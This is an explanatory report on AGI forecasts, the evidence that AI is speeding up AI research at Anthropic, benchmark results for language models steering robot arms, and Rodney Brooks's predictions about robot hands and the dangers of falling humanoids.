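The limits of current AI are harder to measure. Even at an 80 percent success rate, one attempt in five fails, which few employers would accept from an accountant. METR's tasks also have clear goals and take hours, while much professional work takes weeks and begins with finding out what the client wants. AI Futures cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, but only on tasks where somebody could verify the answer. In the evidence generally, AI does best on tasks where a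 computer can quickly check its work, partly because companies can give it almost unlimited practice on them.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050 depends most on whether AI can take over the work of improving AI. If it can, each better model helps produce the next one sooner.

The best public evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They compared scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine results from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing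 power as the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI.

People at Anthropic still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, they said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is much more than the measured effect. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but both figures could be roughly right. Suppose that AI speeds up half of a research project 12 times and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the first half even more would never make the whole project more than twice as fast.

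Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look fast. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot see it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

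Much also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. If those models are as good as their scores suggest, the public will see the evidence within months.

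Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so a doubling of speed leads to continued acceleration only if AI gets better faster than the problems get harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the steps take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and keep shrinking. On paper, infinitely many of them fit into four years. In practice, progress continues until some physical limit stops it. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

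The economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* makes a similar comparison across a network of research fields. Automation can offset diminishing returns because advances in one field make research in others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to know whether they outweigh diminishing returns in AI research.

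People close to AI development tend to expect rapid progress. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, so he has an interest in people believing in rapid progress. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, which would be hard to explain if the talk of rapid progress were only a sales pitch.

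Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to trust them more, but they have also chosen careers that make most sense if progress is fast. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

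### What the sceptics say

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, also quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. Murray said that AI performs too unevenly for such a scenario, that it would need many more practical real-world skills, and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

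Marcus's verdict has held up poorly on the pace of AI. In August the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress on the measures it tracks was running at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. Its self-assessment deserves some suspicion, but the group also recorded failed predictions. The scenario had said China would merge its AI companies' projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the group's measure of public concern about AI had hardly moved. Murray's point about inertia has held up better, because offices, laws and factories take time to adapt even to a model that scores well on tests.

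Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn to predict text and do not acquire a working model of the physical world. One reply is that today's systems learn from much more than text. Companies also train them by letting them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts, which is how they became good at mathematics and programming. This answers LeCun's objection for work that a computer can check, but much less so for handling objects, where each attempt takes real time and can break something.

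### What this means for 2036

The panel's implied chance of about 16 percent by 2036 is probably too low. Its experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, they have tended to underestimate progress in mathematics and software, and they change their views slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. But their definition covers every desk job, and most of the surprises came from mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers. The AI Futures Project's dates seem too early for the same reason. The evidence seems to support about an even chance of AGI, as the institute defines it, by 2036 and perhaps a one-in-five chance by 2030, though both estimates are very uncertain. Superintelligence would have to come later, though perhaps not much later if AI really does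 speed up AI research.

Companies would also have to be using the AI before it could direct an industry of humanoid robots. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to AI that actually does half of them. If he is right, AI that could do 90 percent of these jobs in 2032 might still be doing less than half of them in 2036.

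## Language models put in control of robot arms

Engineers have usually controlled robots that handle objects by writing a program for one task or by training a specialist AI model on recordings of people doing similar tasks. In autumn 2026 several groups showed that general AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can steer a robot arm without either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model the company released on 9 November succeeded in 64.9 percent of attempts on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls two robot arms. OpenAI did not design its GPT-6 Astra to control machines, but according to the Hindustan Times it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to an arm.

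If the model that writes software and proves theorems can also operate an arm, a capable mind makes a capable body more likely.

### From pictures to movements

The leading kind of specialist is the vision-language-action model. The newsletter ChinaTalk, reporting from the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November, explains that developers start with a general model that takes in images and text and outputs text. They then train it further until it outputs robot movements. The finished model works in a loop:

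1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors report the angle of each joint.
2. The model turns the pictures, the joint angles and an instruction such as "put the red ball in the blue bin" into lists of numbers and processes them together.
3. It outputs the next short stretch of movement, for example the angle each joint should reach and how far the gripper should open.
4. The motors carry out the movement, and the loop starts again with new pictures.

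The model learns to find the ball and close the gripper from demonstrations, not from hand-written rules. People record most of these demonstrations by teleoperation. For the real robots in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm of the same design copies the motion while three cameras and the joint sensors record it 25 times a second. Each recorded moment becomes a training example that pairs the pictures, joint angles and instruction with the movement the person made. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, which took about 18 hours in total, or an average of 36 seconds per demonstration.

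A weakness of learning from demonstrations is that they contain few mistakes. Skilled operators rarely make them, and the RoboDojo team checked that every recording showed a completed task. If the model moves the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the resulting scene is one that hardly occurs in the recordings. Its next movement is likely to be slightly worse, which takes the arm further from the recorded scenes.

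### The RoboDojo scores

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups, which test memory, precision, and the ability to handle changed scenes, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. In one task, the robot has to insert tubes into narrow holes. In another, an object disappears on a conveyor belt and the robot must later pick out a matching one. A model gets 50 attempts at each simulated task, for a total of 2,100, and its overall score is the average of its success rates in the five groups.

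In July, Chen and colleagues trained and tested 30 specialist models. The best succeeded in 8.8 percent of simulated attempts, while experts who steered the simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment succeeded in 76 percent. On the real robots, whose tasks included hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger, the best specialist succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts and the human operators in 100 percent. The grippers and motors could therefore do all 18 tasks, and the models failed because they controlled them poorly.

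| What controlled the simulated arms | Success | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 specialist models, July | 8.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without practice | 26.4% | Apple |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% | Anthropic |
| Top entry on the public leaderboard, 6 November | 68.9% | RoboDojo |
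| Human experts by remote control | 76.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after practising each task | 84.1% | Apple |

Anthropic's comparison of Fable with the July specialists, where Fable's score looks most impressive, was already out of date when Anthropic published it. Three days earlier, the best entry on the leaderboard, Q0-Preview, scored slightly higher than Fable.

Anthropic also ran the test itself, at the model's highest effort setting. RoboDojo's July rules require a verified entry to go through the official evaluation system and its model to be published, but Anthropic does not publish Claude. Scores also depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the arms and on how long the model may think. Opus 5.5 scored 39.4 percent in Anthropic's test and 26.4 percent in Apple's. The rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably more informative than either score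 alone, because the same company tested both models and the newer one did more than twice as well.

### Steering an arm without demonstrations

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, by Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026), gives the most detailed account of how a general model controls a robot arm. The researchers connect the model to the robot through a "harness", software that passes camera pictures to the model and carries out its commands. The harness contains no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing.

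The model analyzes the pictures and writes a short program that measures the object and works out where to grip it. It then orders a movement, which the harness rejects, with a reason, if the arm cannot make it. The model then compares new pictures with the expected result and writes the next piece of code. It repeats this cycle about 35 times in a typical simulated task. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* traces an older method of having a model write robot code to a 2022 research paper. In the usual form of that method, the model writes the whole program beforehand and cannot change its strategy halfway through.

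In one trial on a real arm, the model was told to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide for the gripper. The model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl over the edge onto the plate. Nobody had given it this method, in the instructions or otherwise.

Apple's team tried 12 such tasks nine times each with Opus 5.5 and a two-fingered gripper. Opus succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for a specialist model, FLUX 3 Action, and 30 for π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The comparison is not quite fair, because Opus could clear the error and carry on when a collision triggered the arm's safety stop, whereas a specialist's trial ended there. Without this advantage Opus succeeded 94 times, still nearly twice as often as the better specialist. Apple also chose the tasks, and several of them reward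 reasoning, such as putting away all the tools except the hammer. When the task was just to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, all three models succeeded every time.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) summarises a RoboDojo study in which Astra was good at understanding what a task meant but weaker at precise control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) scored 48 percent on part of RoboDojo by letting Astra share control with π0.5. Astra corrected the choice of target and prepared the contact, then π0.5 carried out the movement. When Astra alone had to manipulate an object inside a robot hand, it struggled to coordinate the fingers.

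General models are also slow. In Apple's real-world trials, a successful attempt took 280 seconds on average, and the arm stood still for 211 of them while the model reasoned. FLUX took 44 seconds when it succeeded. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that their method is not yet practical, but they expect it to speed up and note that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year. Lower cost doesn't guarantee faster reasoning, but if the reasoning became ten times as fast, the average successful attempt would take about 90 seconds.

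A humanoid on two legs falls over if it has to wait for its next command, unlike an arm bolted to a table. The Galbot Team needed 250 calls to Astra, at about 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of simulated walking. The calls took about two and three quarter hours in total, and the simulator had to pause repeatedly. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that direct control of a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second. The models they timed produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even with the simulator paused, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

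General models do better when they only choose where to go and what to do, and a fast, specialized controller handles balance. With such a controller for the whole body, Astra beat the usual methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks. This combination seems the most likely design for a useful humanoid, at least until general models become much faster.

A human shape makes a robot harder to control. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026) that a wheeled robot moving a block only has to plan positions, because its base is stable, while a humanoid also has to plan forces, speeds and accelerations. He thinks humanoids are rarely the right solution today, although he says they fall over much less than they did a few years ago.

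The pace of change is hard to judge from these studies. In July, Berman and colleagues found that general models completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of simulated kitchen tasks when directing a robot arm step by step. By November, Apple's harness with Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 95 percent on a related set of tasks. The models had improved, but Apple's harness also let them write programs and use software that plans the arm's path, so comparing the two figures overstates how much the models themselves improved.

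### Practice without engineers

Opus 5.5 reached its 84.1 percent on RoboDojo by practising. Bagherieh and colleagues let it attempt each task up to 48 times in practice and keep notes and code in a folder. After each attempt it learned only whether it had succeeded. The model's weights never changed.

One task was to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instruction did not mention that the tile had to be the right way up. After one failed attempt and one successful one, the model enlarged the last picture of each and found that the red symbol was at the bottom in the successful one. It traced the difference to which end of the tile the gripper had picked up, and recorded this. After one more round, it also learned when to open the gripper. Its success rate on layouts it had not practised rose from 10 to 100 percent.

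The 84.1 percent figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because Apple repeated the practice five times for each task and evaluated only the most successful run. In a harder test, the model could try each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and keep only general lessons. This raised its success rate from 26.4 to 57.6 percent, and it also improved on tasks it had not yet tried.

Such notes can be copied. A smaller model, Sonnet 5.5, reached 47.2 percent after its own practice but 69.5 percent with Opus's notes. One robot's experience could therefore help a whole fleet within seconds. Experience may also carry over from simulation to reality. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a small robot had to press a lift button. Experience from a simulation of the task halved the average time it needed with the real button, although the study included only 12 real trials.

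Unitree, a large Chinese maker of humanoids, wants to turn this kind of learning into a product. TechRadar, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that the company is developing an AI system that would let its robots improve without input from human engineers. The studies of Opus and Astra make the idea believable for software. Berman and colleagues also had AI models train controllers for legged robots from scratch in four hours, and newer models did this better than older ones. But a simulator can detect success instantly and reset the scene automatically. In a real workshop, someone or something has to judge the result, put the parts back and replace whatever the robot broke.

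### More data, stronger models or neither

Roboticists disagree about whether today's methods will lead to robots that cope with unfamiliar situations. Specialist models have so far handled such situations badly. On RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, which give credit for partial progress, the best overall specialist scored 22 out of 100 in familiar scenes and 1.6 when the testers changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter.

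Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model had nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do. This seemed like progress because it would be an example of compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar skills in a new way. But according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), the company later found a small amount of related material in the training data that may explain the result.

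That discovery weakens the air-fryer test without making it worthless. A model that can nearly complete a task from a few loosely related examples needs much less data than one that requires a hundred demonstrations, though nearly completing it would not be good enough in a kitchen. But the test no longer shows that π0.7 can do something truly new, and the training data is so large that even the developers may not know everything in it.

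Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls a related difficulty the "blind gymnast" problem. Robots quickly learn spectacular routines because developers can simulate countless repetitions of a movement within seconds. But such a robot performs as if blindfolded, the Hindustan Times explains, and falls when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. General models have almost the opposite problem, because they process their surroundings in detail after every movement but react far too slowly to prevent a fall.

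Some companies expect more data to solve this. Maniformer, a Chinese firm founded in February, told ChinaTalk that it had collected more than a million hours of recordings. It pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with hand-held grippers, and it rejects much of what they send. RoboDojo's specialists had only about 21 hours of demonstrations for the simulated tasks, on top of their earlier training, so their low scores in July are weak evidence of what a million hours could do. Other firms are relying on better simulations, and one entrepreneur predicted that the data collectors would all be gone within a year.

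Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move bins in warehouses, considers the belief in more data fundamentally flawed. He thinks it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person but much harder to build one that moves like a person. He expects robots to start doing useful work in homes in ten years, right at the 2036 limit. LeCun argues that the methods that succeeded with language do not work for robots. At Davos in January he said none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful.

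Apple found that a better general model was a much better robot controller, which LeCun's argument gives little reason to expect. On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks for one arm, the same harness succeeded in 35 percent of attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and 83 percent with Opus 5.5. Apple's researchers trained neither model on robot demonstrations, though outsiders can't see what Anthropic included in its own training. Researchers in Austin had also noticed that better general models controlled robots better, and joked that Astra would put them out of work. OpenAI dissolved its robotics team the same month.

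Hurst's objection has held up better. Astra and Claude have succeeded mostly at slow tasks with stationary arms, and they need help or fail when a robot has to balance or coordinate several fingers. Stronger models will probably solve much of the problem of deciding what a robot should do, but they may do less to help it move well, which also depends on fast reactions and hands with a good sense of touch.

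### One hundred steps in a row

A useful robot has to complete many steps in a row. If a task has *n* independent steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task, then the robot completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To complete all 100 steps nine times out of ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.9 percent per step.

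If each of Apple's 12 tasks counts as one step, Opus's 96.3 percent success rate would give it a 47 percent chance of completing 20 steps in a row and about a 2 percent chance of completing 100.

This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes. Let *r* be the probability that the robot notices a failed step and can still put it right, and allow it one more try. The success rate per step becomes

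*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*.

With *p* at 99 percent and *r* at 90 percent, this comes to 99.89 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent. Recovery reduces the failures per step almost tenfold without any change in the robot's basic skill. General models seem to have their greatest advantage over specialists in recovery. In Apple's trials, specialists often kept attempting an impossible grip until time ran out.

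But recovery only works for mistakes that the robot can reverse. In all four of Opus's failures in Apple's main trials, objects ended up in the wrong place. Cubes missed the plate during pouring in two of them, and a bowl rolled off the table in the other two. A robot that assembles machines could damage parts, for example by stripping a thread or cracking a circuit board. The robot also has to detect its mistake. In one set of simulated tasks, Apple's system wrongly judged almost all its failed attempts successful, although the researchers attribute many of these errors to unclear instructions. A second try also helps little if it fails for the same reason as the first.

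### A robot that assembles its siblings

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, predicted in autumn 2026 that a robot would be able to assemble its own siblings in less than two years, which means by about autumn 2028. The Hindustan Times gives only a brief version of his reasoning, but the full argument seems to be this:

- Assembling a robot is a long series of dexterous acts, such as picking up a part, aligning it and fastening it.
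- AI for robots will improve over the next few years as language models recently have, so robots will soon perform each of these acts reliably.
- AI that can plan the series and connect the acts already exists.
- A robot that can do all this can build another like itself.

The claim about planning has the best support. In Apple's demonstrations, Opus won a game of chess with real pieces and then put them away in the correct drawers. The weakest premise is that robots will soon perform each act reliably. Language models learned from huge amounts of existing text, but there is no comparable supply of recordings of people fastening cables inside robot arms. The skills in Apple's trials, mostly grasping, pushing and pouring, are also easier than fitting connectors and tightening small screws.

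Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot has 300 parts and each takes three steps to install. Even at the improved rate of 99.89 percent a step, a robot building a copy of itself would have only about a 37 percent chance of completing all 900 steps without help. But it would fail only about once per copy on average, and a factory might find this acceptable if a person could fix each failure in a few minutes.

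Gajewski's date is therefore plausible for a demonstration, especially if engineers design the robot to be easy to assemble, arrange the parts in advance and let it work slowly. Unsupervised assembly day after day by 2028 seems much less likely. In either case, the robot's motors, chips and hands would come from suppliers. If the siblings could also assemble siblings, his robot would reach Phase A of the NASA programme.

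## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions on robot hands and walking robots

A robot needs good hands to build copies of itself, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks does not expect robots to have them for at least a decade. Brooks once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review it every January until 2050.

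Brooks dates his predictions in three ways. "No earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means that it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. These are his main predictions about robots, as he repeated them in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*:

| What has to happen | Brooks's date |
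|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!") |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 |
| A robot can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 |
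| A robot can carry a parcel from a van to the inside of the front door | Deployed no earlier than 2028 |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or understands that of humans as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime |

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction about humanoids for the years to January 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he writes that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new types of mechanical system. In his annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he explains that robot hands are so far behind human ones that they could improve markedly and still be pathetic.

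Brooks has a commercial interest in the subject. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, and investors who expect walking humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years have asked him why the company makes them. If humanoids disappoint, Robust.AI will have fewer rivals for money and customers. The company also promotes his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* on its blog. But he isn't hostile to humanoids as such. He started building them in 1992, and his previous company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body to factories and laboratories.

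### What a hand feels

Brooks makes his case in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. His evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match, move her fingers normally and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

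The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it. They detect the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip, so a person can tighten their grip in time. Receptors in muscles and tendons sense stretch and force.

A video records none of this. It can show where someone's fingers are as they tighten a screw, but a loose screw and an overtightened one may look the same. Brooks cites announcements and press reports that Figure and Tesla were going to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people at work.

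Teleoperation has a similar weakness. The essay quotes Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI and notes that operators usually get no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. He estimates from videos that the resulting movements are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels but not for plugging in a connector.

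Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical robot control model maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In Apple's experiments, Claude already worked more like this, planning and checking as it went, but it checked slowly and used cameras instead of touch.

### Why speech and pictures may be poor precedents

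Companies that train robots on large amounts of data can point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved dramatically once researchers stopped writing detailed rules and let a neural network learn from examples.

Brooks replies that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech software usually cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. These methods grew out of telephone engineering, which had established how much of a voice listeners need to hear to understand it. Image recognition advanced rapidly with networks that look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual system in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into words and parts of words, and writing itself was invented to preserve language.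 Nobody has developed a comparable technology for recording, transmitting and replaying touch.

This is a good reason not to assume robotics will repeat the success of language models, but it doesn't show that learning from video will fail. A reader pointed out under the essay that sceptics long argued a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. Language models became fluent anyway, though the same reader conceded that the models had far more data to learn from than robots do.

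Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works in an office. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from that of a factory worker or nurse. He regularly reaches into a bag that he can't see into, recognises several objects by feel and pulls out the one he wants.

### How far cameras can go

In September 2025 Holson published a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of 15 household tasks, which accidentally tested part of the argument. He chose tasks just beyond the ability of robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. Brooks recommended the list in his essay as tasks any eight-year-old can do.

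Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, without any force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robot used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a window. The camera on its wrist shows the rubber fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that this happened about 15 months sooner than he had expected. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

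Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), is more modest, reporting an average success rate of 52 percent on the tasks. The robot could not hang up an inside-out dress shirt, a challenge Brooks had singled out, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It peeled an orange only with a tool the rules did not allow. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

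These results weaken Brooks's explanation more than his forecast. Robots used cameras instead of touch in several tasks that both he and Holson had considered too hard for cameras, but a robot that succeeds half the time in a laboratory is not deployable.

### Robots with a sense of touch

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute tested something close to Brooks's bag in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They mounted a cheap pressure-sensitive pad on each of a gripper's two fingers and ran 1,000 trials. On three tasks, they compared models with and without touch, and with and without a wrist camera. All the models also received images of the scene from other cameras.

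| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker pen out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Put a plug in a socket | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped most when the gripper hid the object or had to keep pressing on something. The robot put a rigid block in a box in 60 percent of trials with or without touch. Adding the wrist camera to touch seemed to make two tasks harder. The researchers can't explain why, and it may be chance. They used only one type of robot, one sensor and one training method. The plug task is the most relevant to robots that build robots, because assembly involves many connectors. Even with touch and every camera, the robot failed at it half the time.

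The study also weakens Brooks's point about preparing the data. Each pad measures pressure at 512 points in a grid. Yang and colleagues turned the grid into a greyscale image and fed it to the same network, already trained on ordinary photographs, that processed the camera images. They did not have to invent a special way of processing touch, at least for simple pressure readings.

Other groups are working on the shortage of recorded touch. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a glove that records a person's finger movements and the pressure on each fingertip, without a robot. They collected 1,000 demonstrations by people and 150 by a remotely controlled robot for each of five tasks, including turning a single page, screwing in a light bulb and sorting balls that look alike but feel different.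 A five-fingered robot hand trained on both sets succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for the best rival method that used touch. Its performance was still improving when the team added the last human demonstrations. Some of the researchers work for Sharpa Robotics, which makes the hand.

This is roughly the kind of data that Brooks said companies should collect, though the glove reduces touch to four readings per fingertip, 20 in all. Richer readings seem to help. In *DexTac* (2026), a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences recorded where an object pressed on the hand as well as how hard. When handling small syringes, their robot did about 32 percent better than versions that recorded only force.

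Robots may also need less touch data than expected. The model in *SimpleTouch* (2026) learned to use touch to control a robot only from demonstrations of the tasks themselves. It averaged 71.3 percent on four real-world tasks, compared with 62.5 percent for an older model that had large-scale general training in touch control. The older model was better at carefully feeling its way before acting, which matters in delicate work.

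*The Economist* went much further than any of these studies, reporting in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times that the top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told the magazine that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but are less sensitive than human ones. People can easily feel a single grain of sand or a small difference in temperature. Giving a robot this sensitivity would be both a programming and an engineering challenge.

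The magazine and Brooks can both be right if they mean different things by dexterity. A mechanical hand may have fingers as fast, strong and flexible as a person's, while the robot still can't feel or react well enough to use them. Brooks also says "deployable", so the hand must also keep working for years. He writes in his essay that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two parallel fingers or a suction cup.

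Durability is a hard standard to meet. Reflex, a New York company whose wheeled humanoid has pincers, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends once a second during an eight-hour shift would reach that number after 694 working days. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research, where a worn-out hand matters less than on a production line.

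### The energy of a fall

Brooks's other prediction for 2036 is about walking. People's tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. According to Brooks, today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs whenever they start to tip. If such a robot falls, its metal legs can hit someone hard. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He has not gone near one since a Digit, Agility Robotics's humanoid, fell over close to him a few years ago.

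People who have stood next to a small humanoid may find this exaggerated, but size makes a large difference. The energy that a falling robot releases is

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. If an engineer doubles all of the robot's dimensions and uses the same materials, its mass grows eightfold (2³) and its centre of mass has twice as far to fall. The energy therefore grows 16-fold. In general, making the robot *s* times as long in every direction multiplies the energy by *s*³ × *s*, or *s*⁴.

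Suppose a full-size robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres when it falls. The fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 24-kilogram sack dropped from two metres. A copy with half the height and the same proportions would weigh 7.5 kilograms and release about 29 joules, as much as a 1.5-kilogram bag dropped from two metres.

Brooks calculates that a robot of twice the size has eight times the energy, but the correct figure for a fall is 16. He reasons that the force needed for the same acceleration grows with the mass. However, energy is force multiplied by distance, and the distance doubles too. Eight would be right for a leg that hits someone at the same speed regardless of its size. In his January scorecard, Brooks writes that the danger grows roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. He presumably means the cube of its height, because the cube of its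 weight would make the larger robot 512 times as dangerous. The higher figure for a fall strengthens his argument, because it means large robots are more dangerous than he calculated.

But manufacturers don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. A full-height robot that weighs only 30 kilograms would release half as much energy when it fell, though still eight times as much as the half-size copy. Brooks acknowledges that many companies are making their humanoids lighter, but he objects that such robots can't carry much or support an elderly person, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid in the home.

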